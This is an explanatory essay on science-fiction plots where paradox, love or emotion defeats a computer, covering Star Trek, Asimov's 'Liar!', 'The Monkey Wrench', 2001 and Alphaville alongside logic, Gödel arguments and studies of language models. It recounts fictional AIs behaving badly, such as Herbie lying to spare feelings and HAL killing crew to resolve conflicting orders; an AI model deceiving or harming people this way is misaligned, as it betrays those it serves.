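# Stories in which emotion, creativity or paradox defeats an artificial intelligence, and whether they mislead

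## What these plots are and how a story could mislead

In "The General", a 1967 episode of the British television series *The Prisoner*, the rulers of a prison village own a mainframe computer that can supposedly answer any question. They are about to ask it who has been helping their prisoner, Number Six, when he tells them there is one question it cannot answer. He feeds in the question "Why?", and the machine smokes and destroys itself. Two men die in the 	process.

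On the day of that broadcast, 3 November 1967, American viewers of *Star Trek* watched the crew burn out an android's mind with the liar paradox, a sentence such as "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Both episodes have what can be called a defeat plot, in which a machine stronger than its human opponents loses because of a supposed mental weakness or a single hidden flaw. Jason Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, an article for a film and fiction website, lists the usual weapons as love, sacrifice, chaos, paradox, emotion, improvisation and poetry. A film in which somebody simply blows up the computer does not have a defeat plot, because the explosion implies nothing about how machines or people think.

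The defeat makes sense only if machines have a certain weakness and people have the matching strength. These paired claims are the story's premises.

| Kind of defeat | Premise about the machine | Premise about people |
|---|---|---|
| Paradox | A contradiction, or a question without an answer, halts or wrecks it | People can meet a contradiction and carry on |
| Love | It cannot handle feeling, so feeling disables it or escapes its notice | Love gives people a strength or insight that calculation cannot supply |
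| Intuition | It can only calculate, and calculation sometimes gives the wrong answer | Hunches come out right where calculation fails |
| Originality | It can only rearrange what its makers put into it | People make things that are really new |
| Last-minute virus | The whole system hangs on one flaw, which an intruder can reach and the machine cannot mend in time | A few people can find the flaw and exploit it at the first attempt |

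The virus plot differs from the others because the weakness is in the machine's engineering, and the machine might otherwise think perfectly well. It still belongs with them because, as in the others, one clever move defeats an opponent that armies could not stop. *WarGames* (1983) is also a borderline case. Its computer stops because it learns something, and whether that counts as a weakness is debatable.

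Either premise can be false while the other is true. Machines may lack intuition, but human hunches may be no better than a coin toss in the situation the story describes. Or people may be original, but if machines are too, originality gives neither an advantage. A machine may also lack something without being at a disadvantage. A chess program has no feelings about chess and still beats grandmasters. A writer who wants love to defeat a computer therefore needs the computer to lose because it cannot love.

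Written science fiction had machine rebellions, and rebellions against machines, long before 1967. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Computers*, artificial brains in the early pulp magazines tended to go mad and turn on their creators, and revolts against a mechanical mind that rules society "have long been commonplace". But writers had alternatives to the defeat plot. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a benevolent machine chooses to leave humanity so that people will not stagnate in its care, and by 1950 Isaac Asimov was arguing for a machine-run society. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a critical survey of speculation about AI, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba holds that science fiction mostly uses AI as a metaphor but often slides into clichés that reveal a belief in human exceptionalism, the idea that people stand apart from everything else. The right-hand column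 of the table gives five versions of that belief.

### How often the machine loses

Boyd sorted 157 films by their endings. In 81 of them, the characters avert the threat. In 20, the machine wins for good by killing, enslaving or permanently ruling humanity, which Boyd calls "full doom". The other 56 feature AI but no catastrophe of that kind. Excluding those 56, the machine loses in 81 of 101 films, or about 80%.

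This is one enthusiast's coding, and the article is inconsistent about its sample. The table has 157 films, but an earlier sentence gives the number as 61. Boyd defines a class called "threat ongoing" for films that end with the danger still alive, but the table omits it. The text puts full doom at roughly one film in nine, although 20 out of 157 is closer to one in eight. These problems are unlikely to reverse the result. Even if 16 of the 81 averted threats belonged in the missing class, the machine would still lose in 65 of 101 films, nearly two thirds.

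The larger limit is that "averted" covers any way of stopping the machine, and Boyd remarks that the usual way is explosives. The 80% therefore roughly measures how often threatening machines lose on screen, but it is only an upper bound on how often they lose through a defeat plot. Boyd gives no count of the films in which love or a paradox stops the machine.

### Good-story bias

A record this lopsided matters only if it affects what people expect of real machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to think it might in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its prospects. Much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction. If films, television and novels shape their sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the chance of whatever makes a good story, because writers pick those scenarios and familiarity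 makes them seem likely. Bostrom called this good-story bias.

Bostrom's example is that hardly anyone has seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successors. He thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes beating back an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". His remedy is to give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

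Boyd's count shows why films are a poor sample. A viewer who treated the 101 threatening machines as observed cases would conclude that such machines lose four times in five. But if the writers chose their endings to suit the story, the viewer would reach the same figure whether the real chance of stopping a hostile superior machine was one in a hundred or ninety-nine in a hundred.

The argument has two limits. First, it is conditional. Bostrom opens it with "Suppose", cites no study of film audiences, and calls the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. Second, a reader could use good-story bias to dismiss the danger as well as the rescue, since a robot uprising makes a good beginning just as a human victory makes a good ending. Grba comes close to this when he complains that Bostrom's later work on superintelligence is full of science-fictional tropes and takes the possibility of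 such a machine for granted. In 2002, Bostrom thought that correcting for the bias shifts probability from thrilling disasters to dull ones, and might even raise the total probability of disaster. Like Bostrom, Grba denies that AI in science fiction offers valid foresight, since it is first of all drama made for popular consumption.

### Generalizing from fictional evidence

Good-story bias concerns which scenarios seem likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and human reasoning, addressed a slightly different problem in the 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, which discusses what happens to a discussion once somebody brings a film into it. The entry *Generalization from fictional evidence* on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, traces the name to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003. It defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions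 about the real world from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction".

Yudkowsky's main point is that a novelist has to follow a "single line through the future", down to the colour of a character's earrings, while a forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes and can say "I don't know". To show how unreadable a story written like a forecast would be, the essay includes a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, with the last 5% spread over outcomes too minor to list.

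Each added detail makes a story's single line of events less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent details, and each has a generous 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Yet the audience remembers the plot as "the one where the computer can't cope with love", which hides how many claims it combines.

Stories can also lead people to skip the work of narrowing down the possible futures. Yudkowsky measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. Picking out one very specific future, such as the one in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules inside a simulated world, might take 100 bits. After 98 bits, only four candidates would be left, so almost all the work lies in getting that far. A person who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has none of the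 evidence that should have led to that question. Even answering "no" keeps the conversation on who would win a war between people and robots, when it might have been on what kinds of artificial mind are possible.

A film can mislead people who don't believe it. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But Yudkowsky noticed that when people heard the words "suppose we build a very smart AI", they would ask whether that had not led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if recalling a war on another planet. He described the film as "not believed, but it is available", alluding to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking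 brains to computers would add little intelligence, he retorted that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then realised that they were arguing about a fictional person's injuries.

A defeat plot could lead to this slip in an ordinary conversation. One person says that a very capable machine might be hard to stop, and another asks whether somebody could just give it a riddle, or whether people would think of something, as they always do. The second speaker gets that "always" from films, though they may know perfectly well that *Star Trek* is made up.

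The essay cannot establish how often this happens. Its evidence is a series of conversations, some journalists' questions and Yudkowsky's own mistake, and people who bring up *The Terminator* may only be looking for a polite way to start discussing an unfamiliar subject. Yudkowsky also accepts that fiction can count a little as testimony, since an author's choice may reflect a best guess about the future and deserve as much weight as that guess. A belief picked up from a film may also be true. If a screenwriter in 1967 supposed that contradictions make computers fail, we can check by examining computers.

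### Three questions for each story

A story misleads its audience about machines only if three things hold together, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

- What does the plot assume? The film or the text has to answer this, and the answer is sometimes surprising, because a story can mock the premise that people remember it for.
- Do audiences come to believe it? Only surveys and experiments with real viewers can show that. A critic's sense of what a film "teaches" is no substitute.
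- Is it false? Here the evidence comes from logic, computer science and psychology, and from the behaviour of AI systems that people can now test.

A false premise that no viewer believes does little harm, and a premise that everyone believes does none if it happens to be right.

The answer to the last question depends heavily on the kind of machine. Writers of the 1950s and 1960s imagined computers that followed instructions written in advance, and several of the premises in the table assume that kind of machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that developers train today's leading systems on examples instead of writing rules for each task. When a system makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, and after many adjustments the system has picked up patterns that nobody wrote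 down. A language model is a system of this kind trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models.

Developers can also run a language model as an agent, connecting it to software tools and letting it take actions towards a goal. The *International AI Safety Report* describes agents as systems that "can act in the world with limited human oversight". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to, and adds that companies' use of agents rose sharply in 2025. Agents are closer than chatbots to the computers in these stories, which run spaceships and missile systems. An agent that handled a paradox badly might abandon a job halfway or mishandle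 somebody's files, rather than just produce a bad paragraph as a chatbot would.

Systems of both kinds have real weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, called their abilities "jagged" because the best systems matched experts on graduate-level science questions but still failed at some basic tasks.

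## A paradox destroys the machine: "Liar!", "The Monkey Wrench" and Star Trek

If contradictions were among those weaknesses, a person could stop a machine with one sentence. Isaac Asimov wrote an early version of that scene in "Liar!", published in John W. Campbell's Astounding Science-Fiction in 1941. Its robot, Herbie, can read minds because of an unexplained fault in its assembly. A fundamental law in its brain forbids Herbie to injure a human being. Since it can see hurt feelings, it counts them as injuries and tells people whatever they want to hear. It assures the psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague loves her, and tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director, Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. The lies are exposed when the colleague mentions that he is marrying someone else, and when Bogert and Lanning talk to each other.

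Calvin takes revenge by asking Herbie what went wrong in the assembly. Herbie knows, but the two men would feel humiliated if a machine solved a problem they couldn't. They also want the answer, so silence would hurt them too. Calvin repeats over and over that he mustn't tell them because the answer would hurt, and that he must because silence would hurt, until Herbie screams and collapses. "I confronted him with the insoluble dilemma, and he broke down," she explains.

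Gordon R. Dickson's "The Monkey Wrench", which appeared in the same magazine in August 1951, uses something closer to the liar paradox. Cary Harmon, a lawyer, visits Burke McIntyre, who works at a weather station in the mountains of Venus. A computer called the Brain takes the measurements and keeps the station habitable, and McIntyre boasts that nothing can break it. Harmon bets that he can break it in one minute. He tells the Brain that it "must reject the statement I am now making", because all the statements he makes are incorrect. The Brain devotes all its circuits to the problem, so Harmon wins the bet.

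The same circuits also kept out the cold. Harmon had flown in just ahead of a blizzard, so his joke has probably killed both him and his host. Schlock Value's *Monkey Wrench*, a blog review of the story, raises the possibility that the two could wait out the storm in blankets, but assumes they are doomed.

Dickson thought about the engineering. Before the bet, McIntyre explains that the Brain has twenty banks of circuits, and that a bank calls on idle ones for help when a problem is too large for it. A strange enough problem could in theory occupy all twenty and crowd out everything else, though he is sure that nothing would burn out. That is roughly what happens. The men die because the Brain is busy with the problem, not because it smokes or goes mad.

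In "I, Mudd", a 1967 *Star Trek* episode that uses the liar paradox, some 200,000 androids trap the crew of the *Enterprise* on a planet and plan to take care of humanity for its own good. The crew first attack the androids with nonsense, as Keith R.A. DeCandido (2016) recounts in *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch*. Two officers dance to music that nobody is playing. Spock, the ship's logical first officer, tells two identical androids that he loves one and hates the other because they are identical. Several androids shut down. Captain Kirk then tells Norman, the android that seems to coordinate the rest, that everything the swindler Harry Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd announces that he is lying. Norman replies, according to TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, that Mudd must then be telling the truth, but cannot be, because he always lies. Norman begs for an explanation and breaks down.

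DeCandido finds this more believable than Kirk's other victories over computers, because he thinks absurd humour is the one thing that might confuse a machine. But he objects that Spock has no reason to assume that one central computer runs all the androids. If Spock had been wrong, the paradox would have disabled only one of the 200,000 androids.

Norman and the Brain also miss an easy way out. Harmon's claim that all his statements are incorrect cannot be true, because then it would be incorrect too. But it can be false if at least one of his statements is correct, for example if he has ever given anyone his real name. The lawyer would then have exaggerated without creating a contradiction. Norman could likewise have concluded that Kirk was wrong and that Mudd sometimes tells the truth. Mudd's own "I'm lying" is a genuine liar paradox if it refers to itself, but it may be true if he means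 his earlier remarks.

### Contradictory goals

Herbie's problem is different, because its beliefs are consistent. Telling the men will hurt them, and so will keeping quiet, which leaves Herbie with no option that its law permits.

Scheduling software often meets this situation, such as when a hospital has too few nurses to cover every shift within the legal limits on working hours. The program reports that no acceptable plan exists, and somebody relaxes a rule. Alternatively, the programmers assign a penalty to each broken rule, and the program picks the plan with the lowest total. By that method, Herbie should keep quiet if telling would do three units of harm and silence two, and it could choose at random if the harms were equal. Herbie's collapse requires both an absolute ban on harm and a designer who never decided what the robot should do when every option breaks the ban. An engineer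 could make that mistake, but it would be a flaw in that design rather than in machines generally.

Kirk's victory in "The Ultimate Computer", from March 1968, also depends on the machine's goal, though the episode is often remembered as another of his paradoxes. Atkinson and Myers (2010), in *Star Trek Re-Watch*, describe how a new computer, M-5, takes control of the *Enterprise*, mistakes a war game for a real attack and kills hundreds of people. When Kirk asks why it must survive, M-5 answers that it must protect people, and that it cannot murder because murder is against the laws of man and God. Kirk persuades it that it has murdered the crew of another ship and that the penalty is death, and M-5 shuts itself down.

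That is a valid argument with no paradox in it: murderers must die, M-5 has murdered, therefore M-5 must die. It works because M-5 has a conscience, which it got when its inventor copied the patterns of his own memory into it, and a machine with no objection to murder would have kept firing. The victory also leaves the *Enterprise* defenceless in front of an angry fleet, and Kirk survives only because the opposing commander holds his fire. Atkinson asks why nobody tried talking to M-5 before it attacked.

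In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), conflicting goals lead the ship's computer, HAL 9000, to kill crew members rather than freeze. The film leaves HAL's motives unclear, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel explains them. HAL's general task is to pass on information accurately, but special orders require it to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL concludes that if the crew is dead, it will not have to lie to them. The surviving astronaut, Dave Bowman, stops HAL by climbing into its core and pulling out the modules by hand.

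HAL found a monstrous plan that satisfied both orders but sacrificed something more important than either. Clarke returned to the conflict in *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), where HAL's designer restarts the computer and later tells it the truth about a danger it will not survive, and HAL cooperates. HAL's case is a more useful warning than "Liar!", where a conflict disables the robot, because a system with incompatible orders may keep working and settle the conflict in a way nobody intended.

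### Why one contradiction proves everything

The idea that contradictory beliefs ruin a reasoner has a real theorem behind it. In classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematics, anyone who accepts a single contradiction can prove any statement. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. For example, someone who accepts both "the airlock is open" and "the airlock is not open" can prove that the Moon is made of cheese.

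1. A and not-A. This is the contradiction that the machine has accepted.
2. A. If both halves hold, the first half holds.
3. A or B. An "or" statement is true whenever at least one of its parts is, and step 2 supplies A.
4. Not-A. This is the other half of step 1.
5. B. By step 3 at least one of A and B holds, and by step 4 it isn't A, so it must be B.

Nothing in the proof depends on what B is about. The same five steps would prove that the Moon is not made of cheese.

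The liar paradox seems to supply step 1 by itself. Classical logic requires the sentence "this sentence is false" to be either true or false, and since each answer leads to the other, it comes out as both. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proposed blocking this by not allowing a formal language to contain a word for truth that applies to its own sentences. People can discuss the truth of those sentences only in a second, richer language, so nobody can write the liar sentence.

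The "explosion" is a figure of speech. A machine that reasoned this way could prove every answer to every question, which would make it useless, but it would not catch fire or fall silent. If Kirk asked whether the androids should return his ship, Norman could prove both that they should and that they should not.

Something close to this can happen in automated theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs. Many of them prove B by assuming not-B and looking for a contradiction. If the starting assumptions already contradict each other, the search can succeed whatever B is. The program runs normally and prints a proof, and the danger is that someone will believe it.

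### Why ordinary programs carry on

Most software never reaches step 2, because it does not draw conclusions from everything it stores. A customer database can record on one line that Mrs Jones lives in Leeds and on another that she lives in Bristol. The program that prints the envelopes reads whichever line its instructions specify. Mrs Jones may never get her letter, but the program does not deduce unrelated claims from the contradiction.

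A programmer who wants to reproduce the liar paradox has to build a loop on purpose. One way is to set a value to "true" and have the program repeatedly replace it with its opposite. The value alternates for as long as the program runs, and the loop occupies one processor while the operating system still gives other programs processor time. Another way is to define a procedure that returns the opposite of its own answer. The procedure has to call itself to finish, and so does each new call. Each unfinished call uses a little memory, and when the memory set aside for these calls runs out, the system stops the program with an error message. Spreadsheets usually detect the problem earlier and display a circular reference warning when a user enters a formula in cell A1 for the opposite of A1.

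Zero divided by zero is arithmetic's version of a paradox. It has no sensible answer, and programs on early computers could crash when they attempted such a division. The usual standard for computer arithmetic now includes a special value called "not a number", or NaN. A calculation that has no answer returns NaN, later calculations that use it generally return NaN as well, and the program can check for it at the end. This is a routine way to handle a calculation that "does not compute", in the catchphrase that television robots of the 1960s made famous.

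Endless loops are a real nuisance, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Engineers get around this by setting a time limit, which works without anyone knowing whether the program would have stopped by itself. The limit sometimes cuts off a calculation that was about to finish. Many computers that control equipment also have a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that restarts the computer if it stops sending a regular signal.

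Dickson's Brain has none of these protections. Harmon's sentence is what engineers now call a denial-of-service attack, an input that ties up a machine and stops it doing its work. Such attacks do succeed, but the fault lies in a design that lets one question take over the circuits that run the heating. Schlock Value points out that the owner of a modern computer would end the stuck program or restart the machine. The review suggests a joke that Dickson did not make, that the designers might have left out the restart button because an infallible computer would never need one.

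In a few cases, commands can also damage hardware. Computer hobbyists call one kind a "killer poke". These commands work by driving a component outside its safe range, and their meaning, paradoxical or not, makes no difference.

### Reasoning with a contradiction on file

Time limits stop a machine from getting stuck, but it still needs a way to decide what to conclude when its sources disagree. The philosopher Nuel Belnap addressed this problem in "How a Computer Should Think" (1977), using a logic that built on work by Michael Dunn. Belnap imagined a computer that answers questions using information from several people, some of whom may be wrong. For each sentence, the computer records whether it has been told that the sentence is true, that it is false, both, or neither.

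| Value of a sentence | Reports the computer has received | Value of its negation |
|---|---|---|
| True | Only that the sentence is true | False |
| False | Only that the sentence is false | True |
| Both | That it is true and that it is false | Both |
| None | Nothing either way | None |

Two rules extend this to longer sentences. "A or B" counts as reported true if at least one part does, and as reported false only if both parts do. "A and B" counts as reported true only if both parts do, and as reported false if at least one part does. An inference is valid if its conclusion counts as reported true whenever all its premises do.

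Suppose the computer on Venus used this logic, and one sensor reported that the hatch was open while another reported that it was not. Let A be "the hatch is open", so its value is Both, and let B be "the heating is on", which has been reported only as false. In the explosion proof, "A and not-A" is supported because reports support both A and not-A, and "A or B" is supported because A is. But no report supports B, so the last step, from "A or B" and "not-A" to B, fails. In classical logic, not-A rules out A, so "A or B" can be true only if B is. Here the computer has reports of both A and not-A, so "A or B" can rest on A alone and gives B no support.

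The computer can still answer questions about the station. If it has been told, without contradiction, that the heating is off and the radio works, it evaluates "the heating is on or the radio works" as True. It evaluates "the hatch is open and the heating is on" as simply False, even though that sentence contains the disputed claim about the hatch. If asked whether the hatch is open, it can report that the sensors disagree and that somebody should go and look.

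The liar paradox does no harm here either. L must have the same value as its negation, which is impossible with only True and False. But the negation of Both is Both, and the negation of None is None, so L can take either value and keep it.

To get this safety, Belnap's logic gives up a step that people use every day: the keys are in the coat or the bag, they aren't in the coat, so they're in the bag. A program can still take that step, but only after checking that it has no report that the keys are in the coat. The loss also affects ordinary "if" statements, because classical logic treats "if A then B" as "not-A or B". Later work has looked for better replacements. *Implementing Belnap-Logical Conflation and Implication Operators in Answer Set Programming* (Han, 2020) adds Belnap-style operators, including one for "if", to a programming method that solves problems by searching for sets of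 statements that satisfy given rules.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a network in which one computer reports to a server that a sentence is true only, and another reports that it is both true and false. None of the four values records exactly that combination. To record every combination of the four, the server needs 2^4, or 16, values. Contradictory information therefore requires more bookkeeping, but a designer who expects it can keep it from spreading.

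### What language models do with the liar

Unlike a theorem prover or a hand-written loop, a language model produces its answer one small piece of text at a time, with a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each piece. No step requires it to settle whether a sentence is true before continuing. Its training text also includes many discussions of the liar paradox. Given "this sentence is false", a current chatbot will usually name the paradox, explain why calling the sentence either true or false leads to a contradiction, mention a logician such as Tarski, and finish its answer normally.

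*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes an experiment that gave language models 50 paradoxical tasks, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while confirming that this is obviously false. Each task ended by asking the model to reflect on whether the puzzle caused any inner sense of conflict. The experiment tested whether directing a model's attention to its own processing would make it talk more about itself when it faced a paradox. The answers are weak evidence about any inner conflict, since the prompt brought up the subject, but the experiment was designed on the assumption that a model would keep responding when given a contradiction.

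Models do make mistakes with circular statements. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested four open language models on groups of statements that refer to one another's truth in a circle but have exactly one consistent solution. A small example shows how that is possible. Anna says, "Exactly one of us is telling the truth." Ben says, "Anna's statement is false." To judge Anna we need to know about Ben, and to judge Ben we need to know about Anna, so following the references leads round and round. Trying all four combinations settles it:

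- If both are true, Anna's statement is false after all.
- If both are false, Ben's statement is true after all.
- If only Ben's is true, then exactly one is true, which makes Anna's true as well.
- If only Anna's is true, everything fits.

The models often wrongly declared such puzzles contradictory, and did so 31.0 percentage points more often than for versions with the same answers but no circle. The gap was 36.4 points when the comparison puzzles didn't mention truth, and 37.1 points when the models found their text about equally hard to predict. Bae could recover the correct answers from the models' internal activity for the puzzles without a circle, but not for the circular ones. The difficulty seems to come from structures that step-by-step checking cannot settle, not from self-reference as such.

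Norman and the Brain make this mistake when they find a paradox in a claim that is merely false. Unlike them, a model that reports a paradox that isn't there has got one question wrong and can go on to the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats preliminary work on the liar paradox as a sign that such sentences may strain current models, but not as proof of a fundamental limit.

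Dickson's story has a closer counterpart in reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Some inputs lead them to go over the same possibilities at length, without progress, until they answer or reach their output limit. Contradictory or incomplete questions can cause this, and so can ordinary hard ones. The answer then arrives late or not at all, and the bill is larger. This matters more for an agent, because other work may be waiting for it to finish. Its designers can use the standard engineering remedies of capping each task and running urgent functions, such as heating, on separate systems.

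### Gödel's theorem and the human advantage

The paradox plot also assumes that people can cope where machines cannot. Philosophers have defended a serious version of that claim, starting from a variant of the liar paradox. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel replaced "false" with "unprovable". He showed that for any formal system S (a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply) strong enough for basic arithmetic, one can write a sentence G, in the language of arithmetic, that amounts to "S cannot prove G".

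If S proved G, then S could also prove that it had done so. That would contradict G, and S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G, which is what G states, so G is true. Unlike the liar sentence, G leads to no contradiction.

Turing discussed the consequences in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), where he called them the "mathematical objection". For any given machine, there are questions that it will answer wrongly or not at all, however much time it is given. The objection is that human minds have no such limit. Turing replied that nobody had shown this. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little right to be pleased when a machine does, and that a person who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines, since another might answer the same question. In a 1947 lecture, he had argued that theorems of this kind limit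 machines that are supposed to be infallible, but imply nothing about how intelligent a machine can be if it is allowed to make mistakes.

The philosopher John Lucas turned the objection into a full argument in 1961. Suppose somebody claims that Lucas's mind is equivalent to a certain machine. The machine corresponds to a formal system with its own sentence G, which the machine cannot prove. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so his mind is not equivalent to that machine. He can repeat the argument for any other machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can imitate.

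The argument's weak point is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and S can prove that conditional as well. To assert G outright, Lucas has to know that S is consistent. He may have good grounds to think so for a short list of familiar axioms, but he would have no way of checking a system complicated enough to match a whole human mind. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If Lucas were such a system, he would be in the same position regarding his own G as the machine is regarding its G.

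We also don't know that people are consistent. Most people, including careful experts, hold some beliefs that conflict. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years constructing a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. Penrose replies to such examples that mathematicians can correct their slips, and that what counts is what they could establish in principle. That is a fair reply to a list of mistakes, but it replaces actual mathematicians with ideal ones. The dispute is about whether ideal mathematicians are consistent, or do anything that a computer could not.

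People also seem to have the same kind of blind spot. Lucas, for example, cannot assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" without contradicting himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and assert it without difficulty, yet nobody concludes that everyone else has a superior kind of mind.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, Kirk could not use their argument to disable a machine. A machine that cannot prove G can still run a starship, and G would be an enormously long statement about whole numbers. Despite this limit, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Language models also make mistakes and contradict themselves, so they fit the argument's description of a machine as one consistent system no better than people do.

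### The paradox becomes a joke

Writers were undercutting the device by 1973. In "The Green Death", a *Doctor Who* story from that year, the Doctor puts the liar paradox to BOSS, a computer that claims to be infallible. BOSS pretends to be confused while it calls security. In "The Last Day", an episode of the British comedy *Red Dwarf*, the android Kryten tells another android, Hudzen, that there is no heaven for machines. Hudzen cannot reconcile this with his faith and shuts down, while Kryten is unharmed because he believes he was lying.

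The serious version became rarer in the 1990s. One likely reason is that by then many people had computers at home and knew from experience that when a program fails, they get an error message and restart. Schlock Value now calls Dickson's idea a joke, but grants that people probably thought it was clever in 1951.

Later writers could count on audiences to recognise the trick. In the cartoon *Futurama*, a homicidal robot Santa survives a paradox because he has "paradox-absorbing crumple zones". In the video game *Portal 2* (2011), the computer GLaDOS tries "this sentence is false" on her rival Wheatley, while telling herself not to think about it. Wheatley answers "true" and adds that he may have heard that one before.

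## Love and poetry defeat the machine: Alphaville

In Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965), a secret agent destroys the ruling computer with a riddle. The riddle has an answer, and the computer breaks down because it works the answer out. The film can be mistaken for another paradox story, however. Bright Lights Film Journal's *Technocratic Totalitarianism*, an essay on the film, describes the riddle as paradoxical and the computer as confused by it.

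Alphaville is a city, filmed in the streets and office blocks of Paris, where a computer called Alpha 60 plans everything. Citizens may say "because" but never "why". Weeping is a crime, and the authorities execute a man who cried when his wife died. The hotel rooms contain a dictionary that people call the Bible, and words keep disappearing from it. Natacha von Braun, whose father invented the computer, misses "robin redbreast", "autumn light" and "tenderness". She doesn't know what "love" means.

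Lemmy Caution, an agent from outside Alphaville, has come to destroy Alpha 60. When it interrogates him and boasts that its plans cannot fail, he answers with a riddle. The riddle, which the philosopher Gómez Muller (2020) quotes in full in *Alphaville o la poesía insurrecta*, describes something that stays the same day and night, whose past represents its future, and that moves in a straight line but ends where it began. Alpha 60 doesn't know the answer, but it sets several circuits to work and expects to find it. Caution warns that if it does, it will destroy itself, because it will have become his fellow and his brother, a phrase he borrows from Baudelaire.

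In *Speaking about Godard* (1998), the film theorist Kaja Silverman and the filmmaker Harun Farocki say the answer is time. In Alphaville, only the present officially exists. In their reading of the ending, Alpha 60 discovers that it is made of time and memory, as people are, and this knowledge destroys it. Farocki says, "The computer is defeated through self-consciousness."

Love frees Natacha but does nothing to Alpha 60. Caution gives her poems by Paul Éluard to read, and she gradually recovers the meaning of the missing word. After the computer has failed, he drives her out of the city, and on the road she finally manages to say "I love you". Caution also shoots the guards and the inventor, and Silverman and Farocki list his weapons as love, poetry and violence.

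Even so, most viewers would take from the film the simple premise that a machine cannot understand, predict or use what it cannot feel. Alpha 60's chief engineer tells Caution that the computer calculates the consequences that Alphaville then obeys. When Caution replies that he is a free man, the engineer calls the answer meaningless.

Godard doesn't stick to this premise. When the police come to arrest Caution, they order Natacha to tell him story number 842, a joke that never fails with anyone who can still laugh or cry, and they seize him while he is doubled up laughing. The government has banned emotion, but it evidently keeps a numbered collection of ways to exploit it. Natacha also mentions that Alpha 60 sometimes classifies and encodes the work of the city's few remaining poets, because their work can always be useful for something.

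### Feeling, reading and influencing

The premise treats three abilities as one: having an emotion, recognising and predicting other people's emotions, and influencing people through them. But a person often has one without another. A vet can see that a horse is afraid of an umbrella without sharing the fear. A swindler who courts a rich widow has to know what she longs to hear, but he needn't love her. A man in love can fail to notice that his date is bored.

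Alpha 60 loses track of Natacha because it fails to interpret her emotions, despite plenty of warning. She wept in public when guards beat Caution, and a bystander asked whether she was crying. A computer that could interpret tears, even if it felt nothing, might have sent her to another city or used her affection to find out what Caution was planning. Deep feelings of its own would not have helped Alpha 60 see the danger if it still had no insight into hers.

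The plot of *Alphaville* does not depend on whether machines can have emotions, which is an open question. Many psychologists who study AI empathy assume that today's systems have no emotions, but there is no agreed test. Language models learn from a vast number of sentences written by sad people, so a model's description of its own sadness is poor evidence either way. Emotions may help people make decisions, but that matters more for *Star Trek*'s Kirk and Spock than for Alpha 60.

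Feeling would matter here only if nobody could read or influence emotions without it. Psychologists can test that.

### Language models take emotional intelligence tests

People taking an emotional intelligence test judge what a person in a described situation probably feels, or what would help. In one question, they choose whether Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor is leaving, is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five such tests to six language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, 2025). Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people on whom psychologists first tried the tests.

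| What the test asks for | Models | People | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action for someone in a distressing situation | 78% | 52% | 4.08 |
| The emotion that a situation causes | 78% | 60% | 1.54 |
| The two emotions mixed in a longer story | 85% | 67% | 1.14 |
| Helpful thoughts when you are upset at work | 86% | 56% | 3.10 |
| The best response to an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% | 1.90 |

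Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so all of these are very large. The analysis counts 60 runs of six programs as 60 separate test-takers, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Still, a lead of 18 to 30 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance.

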